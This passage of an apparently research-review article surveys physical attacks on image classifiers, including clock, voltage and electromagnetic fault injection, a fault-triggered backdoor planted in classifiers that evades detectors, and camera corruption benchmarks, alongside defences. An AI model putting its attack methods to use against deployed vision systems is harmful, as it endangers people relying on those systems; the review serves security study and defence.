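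Ordoñez and Yang did not need to know the model's weights and disturbed only about ten clock cycles. An earlier clock attack, described in *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection*, caused over 98 per cent misclassification on eight of nine ImageNet models but disturbed 10 per cent of the clock cycles. However, Ordoñez and Yang built the fault-causing circuit into the same FPGA as the accelerator, which signalled when each classification began.

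Some programs leave out softmax and use only argmax, which goes through the scores and keeps the largest so far. In the three-label example, the program starts with "speed limit" (1), replaces it with "stop" (3) and keeps "stop" when it reaches "yield" (2). If a fault makes the comparison for "stop" give the wrong result, the program still holds "speed limit" when it reaches "yield", and it outputs "yield" because 2 is larger than 1.

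In *Precision Strike* (2025), Malik, Aydin and Aysu used one clock fault to make an FPGA skip a chosen class in this way, succeeding 80 to 87 per cent of the time. They report that accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent to between 7.7 and 14.7 per cent and that other classes were unaffected. These accuracy figures probably cover only pictures of the attacked digit, because accuracy over all ten digits could not fall that far if the other nine were unaffected. The final figures also equal 94.7 minus 87 and 94.7 minus 80.

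Malik and colleagues could choose which label to suppress but not which label replaced it. In *Shuffled-ArgMax*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) could also choose the replacement. They timed two voltage faults by monitoring a microcontroller's power consumption, which shows when the program updates the largest score. They redirected digits to every other possible label, with a success rate of 56.92 per cent.

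### Pulses against a commercial accelerator

In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic pulses to cause repeatable errors in the stick, a USB device that runs neural networks for small computers. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* later reported a larger test of three ImageNet classifiers, with one pulse per trial at a sensitive spot on the chip. In 18 to 31 per cent of trials, depending on the classifier and the timing, accuracy fell below 5 per cent and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. In another 12 to 40 per cent, the device failed and needed restarting.

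The collapse also happened when the pulse came while the device was idle with a model loaded, and the device kept returning labels as usual. Those pulses must have damaged something stored on the device, such as weights or instructions, so the result is closer to a bit flip in memory than to a calculation error.

### A fault that triggers a planted backdoor

For their LATCH attack, Hommes and colleagues first found a fault that they could cause repeatedly, then prepared a classifier to respond to it. This reverses the usual order.

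Hommes and colleagues attacked an ARM Cortex-M4, a microcontroller common in small devices. They found that a fault during the second layer's calculation could change one byte of the layer's output, or feature map, to 127, the largest value a signed 8-bit integer can hold. They then trained classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, setting that byte to 127 and the label to class 7 in a tenth of the training examples. The classifiers learned to answer class 7 whenever the byte was 127 and to work normally otherwise. The researchers could also plant this backdoor in an already trained digit classifier by changing some of its weights, without any training images.

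These are the results in per cent, with the share of attempts in which each method produced the intended fault:

| Pictures | Place of the fault | Accuracy without a fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One input pixel | 99.3 | 34.3 | 32.2 |
| Digits | First layer | 99.4 | 20.2 | 99.9 |
| Digits | Second layer | 99.4 | 17.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Second layer | 84.4 | 5.8 | 100 |

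The digit classifier with rewritten weights had 97.4 per cent accuracy without a fault and gave the planted label whenever the intended fault occurred. The paper's attack success rate of 100 per cent counts only those cases, and the last two columns give the overall success rate. Pulses against the CIFAR-10 classifier worked in about one attempt in 17. Ten attempts would give about a 45 per cent chance of at least one success if they were independent. The attack therefore suits devices that classify continuously better than those that classify a picture once.

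The same one-byte fault did not affect ordinary models, so the harm comes from the planted backdoor. Hommes and colleagues tested four standard programs for finding backdoors. All four detected the version with a faulty pixel in the digit classifier, but only one detected the second-layer version, and none did so in the CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of these programs look for a pattern in the picture that triggers the backdoor, but this attack doesn't change the picture. When the researchers adapted one program to inject the fault itself, it found the backdoor but also rejected nearly every harmless picture.

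The attacker has to tamper with the model before delivery and later get close to the chip. Someone able to tamper with the model could instead plant an ordinary backdoor that responds to a sticker in the scene, which would be easier to use but easier to detect. Hommes and colleagues added a signal to the program to mark the start of the targeted calculation, and they expect the attack to be harder without it.

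### Chips that compute in resistive memory

Some experimental chips store weights as the electrical resistance of cells in a grid and do the arithmetic in the grid itself. Each input is a voltage, and the current through a cell equals the voltage times the cell's conductance, the inverse of its resistance. The currents in a column add up. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the column carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamperes. If the second cell is stuck at zero conductance, the column carries 0.6 microamperes.

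Networks tolerate a moderate number of stuck or drifting cells, but an attacker who has measured these defects can exploit them. Shang, Jung and colleagues (2022) simulated a digit classifier on such a chip in *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*. Their attack calculates each pixel's gradient with and without the defects, then changes the pixels where the two gradients differ most. This made pixel noise more effective. They also proposed ways to deliberately worsen the defects.

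Shang and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the opposite, that these chips' imperfections weaken pixel noise. Both findings could be right, because noise computed for a perfect chip may not suit a defective one, while noise computed for a particular chip can exploit its defects. Sapui's 2025 dissertation on analogue and other experimental AI chips similarly concluded that their tolerance of random noise did not make them resistant to targeted physical attacks.

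### How close the attacker has to be

Projected light and flickering lamps can disturb a camera from metres away, and a sticker needs only a moment at the lens. Disturbing a calculation usually means getting at the chip itself, as Breier and Hou describe:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Laser | The bare chip, with its package removed |
| Clock | The line that supplies an external clock signal |
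| Voltage | The chip's power supply line |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A position close to the chip, whose package can stay closed |

The radio attacks on camera cables are the closest comparison to calculation faults, because they worked over a few centimetres and often through a closed case. A calculation fault also usually has to occur during one particular step, whereas a sticker affects every frame.

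Researchers disagree about which of the cheaper methods is easier. Lee and colleagues prefer clock faults because they are simpler to time and leave the power supply stable. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes clock faults as more predictable than voltage faults but harder to deploy, because the attacker must reach the clock circuits. Which method is easier probably depends on the chip, since Breier and Hou note that this kind of clock attack doesn't work on a device that generates its own clock signal.

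Software can sometimes cause the same faults remotely. Ordoñez and Yang describe how *Lightning* (2021) used software to lower the voltage of a graphics processor. This made a digit classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong label in 67.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 98 per cent for pixel noise. Faults are less precise than pixel noise, which can be improved over many tries, and they have to work during one calculation.

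*DeepStrike* (2021) describes an attacker who rents part of the same cloud FPGA as the victim and overloads the shared power supply. The researchers tested this on a development board, not a commercial cloud service. Ordoñez and Yang put the largest loss of accuracy at 14 per cent.

### Checking the calculation

Programmers can protect softmax with fairly little extra computation. Lee and colleagues' version counts the rounds of the loop and checks that the probabilities add up to 1. The faulty probabilities in the three-label example, 1, 0 and 0, also add up to 1, so the program calculates each exponential again before dividing by the stored sum. The total is then (2.72 + 20.09 + 7.39) / 2.72, or about 11.1 instead of 1, and the program stops.

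In 10,000 attacked classifications, the protected program detected 9,256 faults. Most of the remaining pictures got the right label because the attack had failed. With the protection, softmax took 89 per cent longer, but softmax is a tiny part of the whole calculation. An attacker who only wants to disable the classifier still succeeds, because a stopped program returns no label.

Wu and colleagues protect argmax by going through the scores in random order, checking that the loop finishes and verifying the decision a second time. This cut their own attack's success rate from 56.92 per cent to zero.

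Hommes and colleagues repeat individual calculations with different random numbers and compare the results. To calculate a × b + c, the program picks a random r and works out (a + r) × b + c − r × b, which gives the same answer, then does this again with another r. If a = 5, b = 3 and c = 2, r = 4 gives 29 − 12 = 17, and r = 7 gives 38 − 21 = 17. A fault in only one of the calculations would make the results differ.

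A similar protection for copying pixels raised an alarm for 21.4 per cent of 500 test pulses, and no fault got through undetected. Two well-timed faults could still defeat it, but the test equipment couldn't deliver a second strong pulse soon enough. Protecting the multiplications this way takes ten instructions instead of one and would make them about ten times slower.

Sensors can detect the disturbance that causes an error instead of the error itself. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues use a neural network to detect voltage faults from the chip's clock signal. Ordoñez and Yang suggest a circuit that detects when signals arrive too late.

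Owners of a finished product such as the Neural Compute Stick can't change its circuits, so *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* recommends checks by the host computer, including classifying a reference picture with a known answer. If the answer is wrong, the computer can reload the model, which restored normal accuracy after every lasting collapse in the tests. As with DeepDyve, repeating the classification wouldn't correct the label, because the model itself is damaged.

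## Random faults compared with optimised faults

A random fault often causes part of the damage that an optimised fault of the same kind does. Comparing the two shows how much of the failure comes from the classifier and how much from the attacker's choice of fault.

### Ordinary camera faults

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through a car camera part by part and listed 26 ways it can fail, from ice on the lens to an ISP that stops removing noise. They reproduced most of the faults that leave a visible mark, in 130 configurations. They then tested six car detectors, but no pure classifiers, on 480 or 500 damaged images of street scenes from KITTI.

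These are the average precision scores, in per cent, of the four detectors that use a single camera. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring detector to the highest:

| Fault | Average over the patterns tried | Worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89 | – |
| Dirt on the lens (36 patterns) | 84–88 | 74–78 |
| Scratched lens (16 patterns) | 82–87 | 60–72 |
| Raindrops (5 patterns) | 67–74 | 21–41 |
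| Uncorrected colour fringes (4 settings) | 10–31 | 1–14 |

The fringes appear because a lens bends each colour slightly differently, and the ISP normally corrects them. Losing that correction did far more harm than dirt or scratches, although a person can still see the cars easily. By contrast, 500 dead pixels scattered over the picture lowered no detector's score by more than about 4 points.

An average scratch lowered detectors' scores by 2 to 6 points, and the worst of the 16 lowered them by 17 to 28. Picking the worst scratch from a small collection therefore multiplied the damage several times, even though nobody designed the scratches. Every detector also scored slightly higher with at least one fault than with none, as some did with cracked glass. Ceccarelli and Secci treat nearly all these gains as chance fluctuations.

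They also tested a driving program in a simulator with 17 of the faults, using 150 runs for each. The program had 4 collisions with clean pictures and 5 with a single dead pixel. Strong blur, heavy noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst faults. The broken lens did relatively more harm here than scratches did to the detectors. Some runs succeeded even with a black picture, because the car drove blindly down a straight, empty road.

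### Corruption tests for classifiers

Classifiers have a standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of artificial damage to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity. The types include noise, motion blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression. For each type, they compare a model with the older classifier AlexNet:

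corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five levels / sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same levels

If a model gets 30, 35, 45, 55 and 65 per cent of the pictures wrong for one type and AlexNet gets 60, 70, 80, 85 and 95 per cent wrong, the model's score for that type is 230/390, or 59 per cent. Its overall score is the average over all 15 types, and lower is better. ResNet-50, trained only on clean pictures, scored 76.7 per cent. It made 45 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures but only 11 per cent fewer on pictures blurred as if by frosted glass.

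Recent models do much better. On what appears to be the same scale, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for Meta's DINOv3 model with a simple classifier trained on top, and 22.7 to 30.0 for three leading rivals. This robustness may not extend to every fault or task. In the radio-interference test of face matchers, DINOv3 was the model that rejected every matching pair at the strictest threshold.

Accuracy is still poor for smaller models and less familiar kinds of damage. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of ways to speed up vision transformers, tested two small models on two newer sets of corruptions at the highest severity. Average accuracy was 47 to 51 per cent on one set and 41 to 43 per cent on the other, but only 15 to 17 per cent on images damaged by bit errors.

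*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 kinds and levels of damage. On a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Enlarging the picture badly or stretching it locally lowered scores by up to 34 points. The model with the largest loss scored 88 per cent with clean pictures and 40 per cent with no picture, so the damage removed about 70 per cent of its gain from seeing the picture.

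These tests imitate damage in software, so their scores may not predict how models perform with real damaged cameras. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared scores on artificially corrupted images with scores on real images taken in bad conditions, using models that label every pixel of a street scene. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the measure. That supports using artificial damage to rank models, but the real images were degraded by bad weather and darkness, not by broken cameras. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also points out that the standard tests group corruptions by convenience, not by the stage of the camera at which they arise. *RAW-Adapter* partly addresses this with a test that damages the raw data, including simulated sensor damage, before the ISP processes it.

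### Three explanations and what they predict

The competing explanations of why image models are so brittle make different predictions about faults:

| Explanation | Random faults | Optimised faults |
|---|---|---|
| Models rely on texture and other shortcuts | Do most harm when they destroy fine detail, even if shapes stay clear | Work best when they add misleading detail |
| The training pictures contain too few damaged ones | Do little harm once similar damage is in the training data | Weaken in the same way |
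| Models are sensitive to a few worst-case directions | Do little harm when small | Do much more harm than random faults of the same size, especially if the attacker has many options |

The results for blur fit the texture explanation. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that links models' sensitivity to blur, which removes fine detail, to their reliance on texture. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, no detector kept a score above 60 per cent under a blur that left the cars recognisable. However, strong noise also hides texture, and Saxena and colleagues' models often tolerated it. Texture also explains little about some optimised faults. A sticker on the lens produces only soft patches, yet six dots made ResNet-50 label a street sign as a guitar pick.

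The evidence for the effect of training data is stronger. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared classifiers trained on real photographs with similar ones trained on computer-generated pictures, which rarely contain noise or blur. On pictures with motion blur, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs got 47.6 per cent right, and a similar classifier trained on generated pictures got 5.6 per cent. The classifiers trained on generated pictures were also weaker relative to their accuracy on clean pictures, so the gap isn't just a difference in general quality.

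Training data may also account for much of the recent progress on ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found pictures much like those in ImageNet-C in LAION, a huge collection of web images that many models train on. They built a new test from six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as pictures cut into bent vertical strips. Across 58 models, scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, but scores on the new test varied widely and were much lower on average.

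The training-data explanation is limited because a model doesn't learn to handle damage in general. According to *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), training on one kind of corruption fails to protect against unseen kinds, although starting from a model trained on a very large collection helps. An attacker can search for a kind of damage that the training pictures did not include.

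### What the attacker's choice adds

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case from worst-case robustness. ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier is right across many kinds of damage, while an attacker looks for the single change that does the most harm. Suppose a classifier fails on one in every 1,000 possible layouts of raindrops. Its average accuracy is 99.9 per cent, but an attacker who tries 1,000 random layouts has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that causes an error.

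*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can resist random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Several of the fault studies described earlier make the same comparison by testing a random and an optimised version of one fault:

| Fault | Measure | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips in ResNet-18 | Accuracy lost, in points | Under 1 (100 flips) | 69 (13 flips) |
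| Scratches on a lens | Change in estimated distance | 3% | 32% |
| Simulated raindrops | Accuracy lost, in points | 3 and 23 (two layouts) | 60 |
| Coloured ovals on a lens | Stop signs missed | 21% | 42% |
| Striped light on a stop sign | Frames misread | Almost none | 54.5% |

In every row, the optimised fault does more harm than the random one, as the worst-case explanation predicts. The gap is widest for bit flips, where the attacker can choose from millions of bits, and narrowest for the ovals, which the lens optics keep soft and large. This pattern also fits the explanation, although the measures differ too much for an exact ranking.

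The table also shows damage that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Random ovals caused half as many missed stop signs as optimised ones, and the worse of the two random raindrop layouts did more than a third of the damage of the optimised layout. Much of the failure from faults that cover a large part of the view would happen without an attacker, while nearly all of the failure from bit flips and striped light depends on the attacker's choice of fault.

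Optimising a fault often gives the attacker control over the kind of error the model makes. For example, the optimised ovals hid far more stop signs than the random ones but hardly any more of the other objects.

### Whether training against pixel noise helps

Adversarial training against pixel noise should also protect against physical attacks if small, carefully chosen changes were the only problem. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this on two classifiers. One recognised the faces of ten people, and the attacker added patterned glasses frames that covered 6.5 per cent of the picture. The other read road signs, and the attacker put stickers on 40 stop signs. Both attacks were white-box and simulated on digital pictures.

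The best version of the face classifier was trained on noise of up to 8/255. Its accuracy on clean pictures dropped by about 20 points to below 70 per cent, and strong attacks with the glasses still pushed it below 40 per cent. The accuracy of the best version of the sign classifier fell below 50 per cent. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, kept accuracy slightly above 60 per cent for the signs, but accuracy with the glasses was below 20 per cent even under fairly weak attacks.

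The same models resisted pixel noise much better, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the training had prepared them for the wrong attack. The researchers propose training against a small rectangle that the attacker can place anywhere in the picture and fill with any pattern. They report that this makes models highly robust to the glasses, the stickers and a printed-patch attack. A rectangle resembles a sticker or a large raindrop more than faint noise does, but it doesn't imitate blur or a colour shift.

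In the later studies described above, a classifier hardened against pixel noise was weaker behind a real camera. Training on the fault itself worked against a printed patch, partly helped against radio stripes, and failed against newly optimised scratches and bit flips.

Training against attacks may be more useful for random changes than for optimised ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence of this type that attackers had already bypassed, and it still made a classifier's answers considerably steadier under common small changes.

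### Comparing models with people

For years, people were clearly better than models at recognising damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which people outperformed networks on noisy and blurred pictures, even after the networks had trained on the same kind of damage. They also cite an experiment in which people and networks made different mistakes.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with their six new distortions. In a dark laboratory, 19 students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, giving 11,400 answers in total. The best models now matched or beat the best of the students.

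The result depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, and they deliberately included pictures that are hard for people. All six distortions are artificial, though one, with shifted strips and false colours, resembles the stripes that radio interference causes. A test using ordinary blur and dirt might give a different result.

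Matching human performance on pictures with random faults is weak evidence that a classifier can withstand optimised faults, because a person wouldn't notice many optimised faults, such as flickering light on a sign or a flipped bit in memory.

### Adding radar to the camera

People often suggest adding a second type of sensor to make a car less dependent on its cameras. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much radar helps by applying eight camera attacks to nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes, while leaving the radar data intact. Three attacks used ordinary blur, four used motion blur like that caused by sound, and one simulated an extra lens in front of the camera. They set the strength of each attack by hand and did not search for a form that would fool a particular model.

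Two of the five models detect objects. The strongest attacks cut their average precision by roughly a quarter, from 0.363 to about 0.27 for RADIANT and from 0.473 to about 0.35 for CRN. The other three estimate distances, and their results varied more. Under the weakest vertical motion blur, the average error rose by 251 per cent for one model, 104 per cent for another and 48 per cent or less for the third. The paper's text gives only the 251 per cent figure, as if it applied to all three.

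The attacks changed only the pictures from the front camera, one of six around the car in nuScenes, so a loss of a quarter doesn't show that radar preserved most of the performance. At full strength, seven of the eight attacks reduced RADIANT's score to between 0.270 and 0.272. Most likely, the model had stopped detecting almost anything in the front view and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a version without radar, which would show how much radar contributed.

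The design of the models also suggests that radar helps little. Detectors of this type commonly find objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar readings that match them. If the camera misses a car, the car's radar echo may go unused. Removing 70 per cent of the radar readings lowered the scores by less than 2 points, so the detectors depended mostly on their cameras even when everything worked.

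Zhou and colleagues propose that the software should continually estimate each sensor's reliability and rely less on any sensor that disagrees with the others. They haven't built or tested such a system. They also only simulated their attacks, and the earlier experiment with sound and a phone in a moving car showed that simulated success rates can differ a good deal from real ones.

### Tests on commercial cars

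A few researchers have tried attacking the sign readers in production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, with no change to the camera, and presents this as the first success of its kind.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four car models from leading brands with stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour signs. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers on the attacks.

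Because these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could read it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and the results at each are independent. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of cases. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, of cases.

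By this reasoning, a projected ghost of a sign might threaten a commercial car more than a translucent patch that hides 42 per cent of stop signs. The calculation underestimates the risk to the car if errors in successive frames are related, which is likely for a fault that stays on the lens. The field tests used stickers on signs, so they don't show how commercial systems would respond to a damaged or disturbed camera.

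Guesmi and colleagues write in their survey that adversarial attacks "have manifested in real-world scenarios". Their example is an experiment in which a printed picture still fools a classifier under different lighting, not a reported attack on somebody's system.
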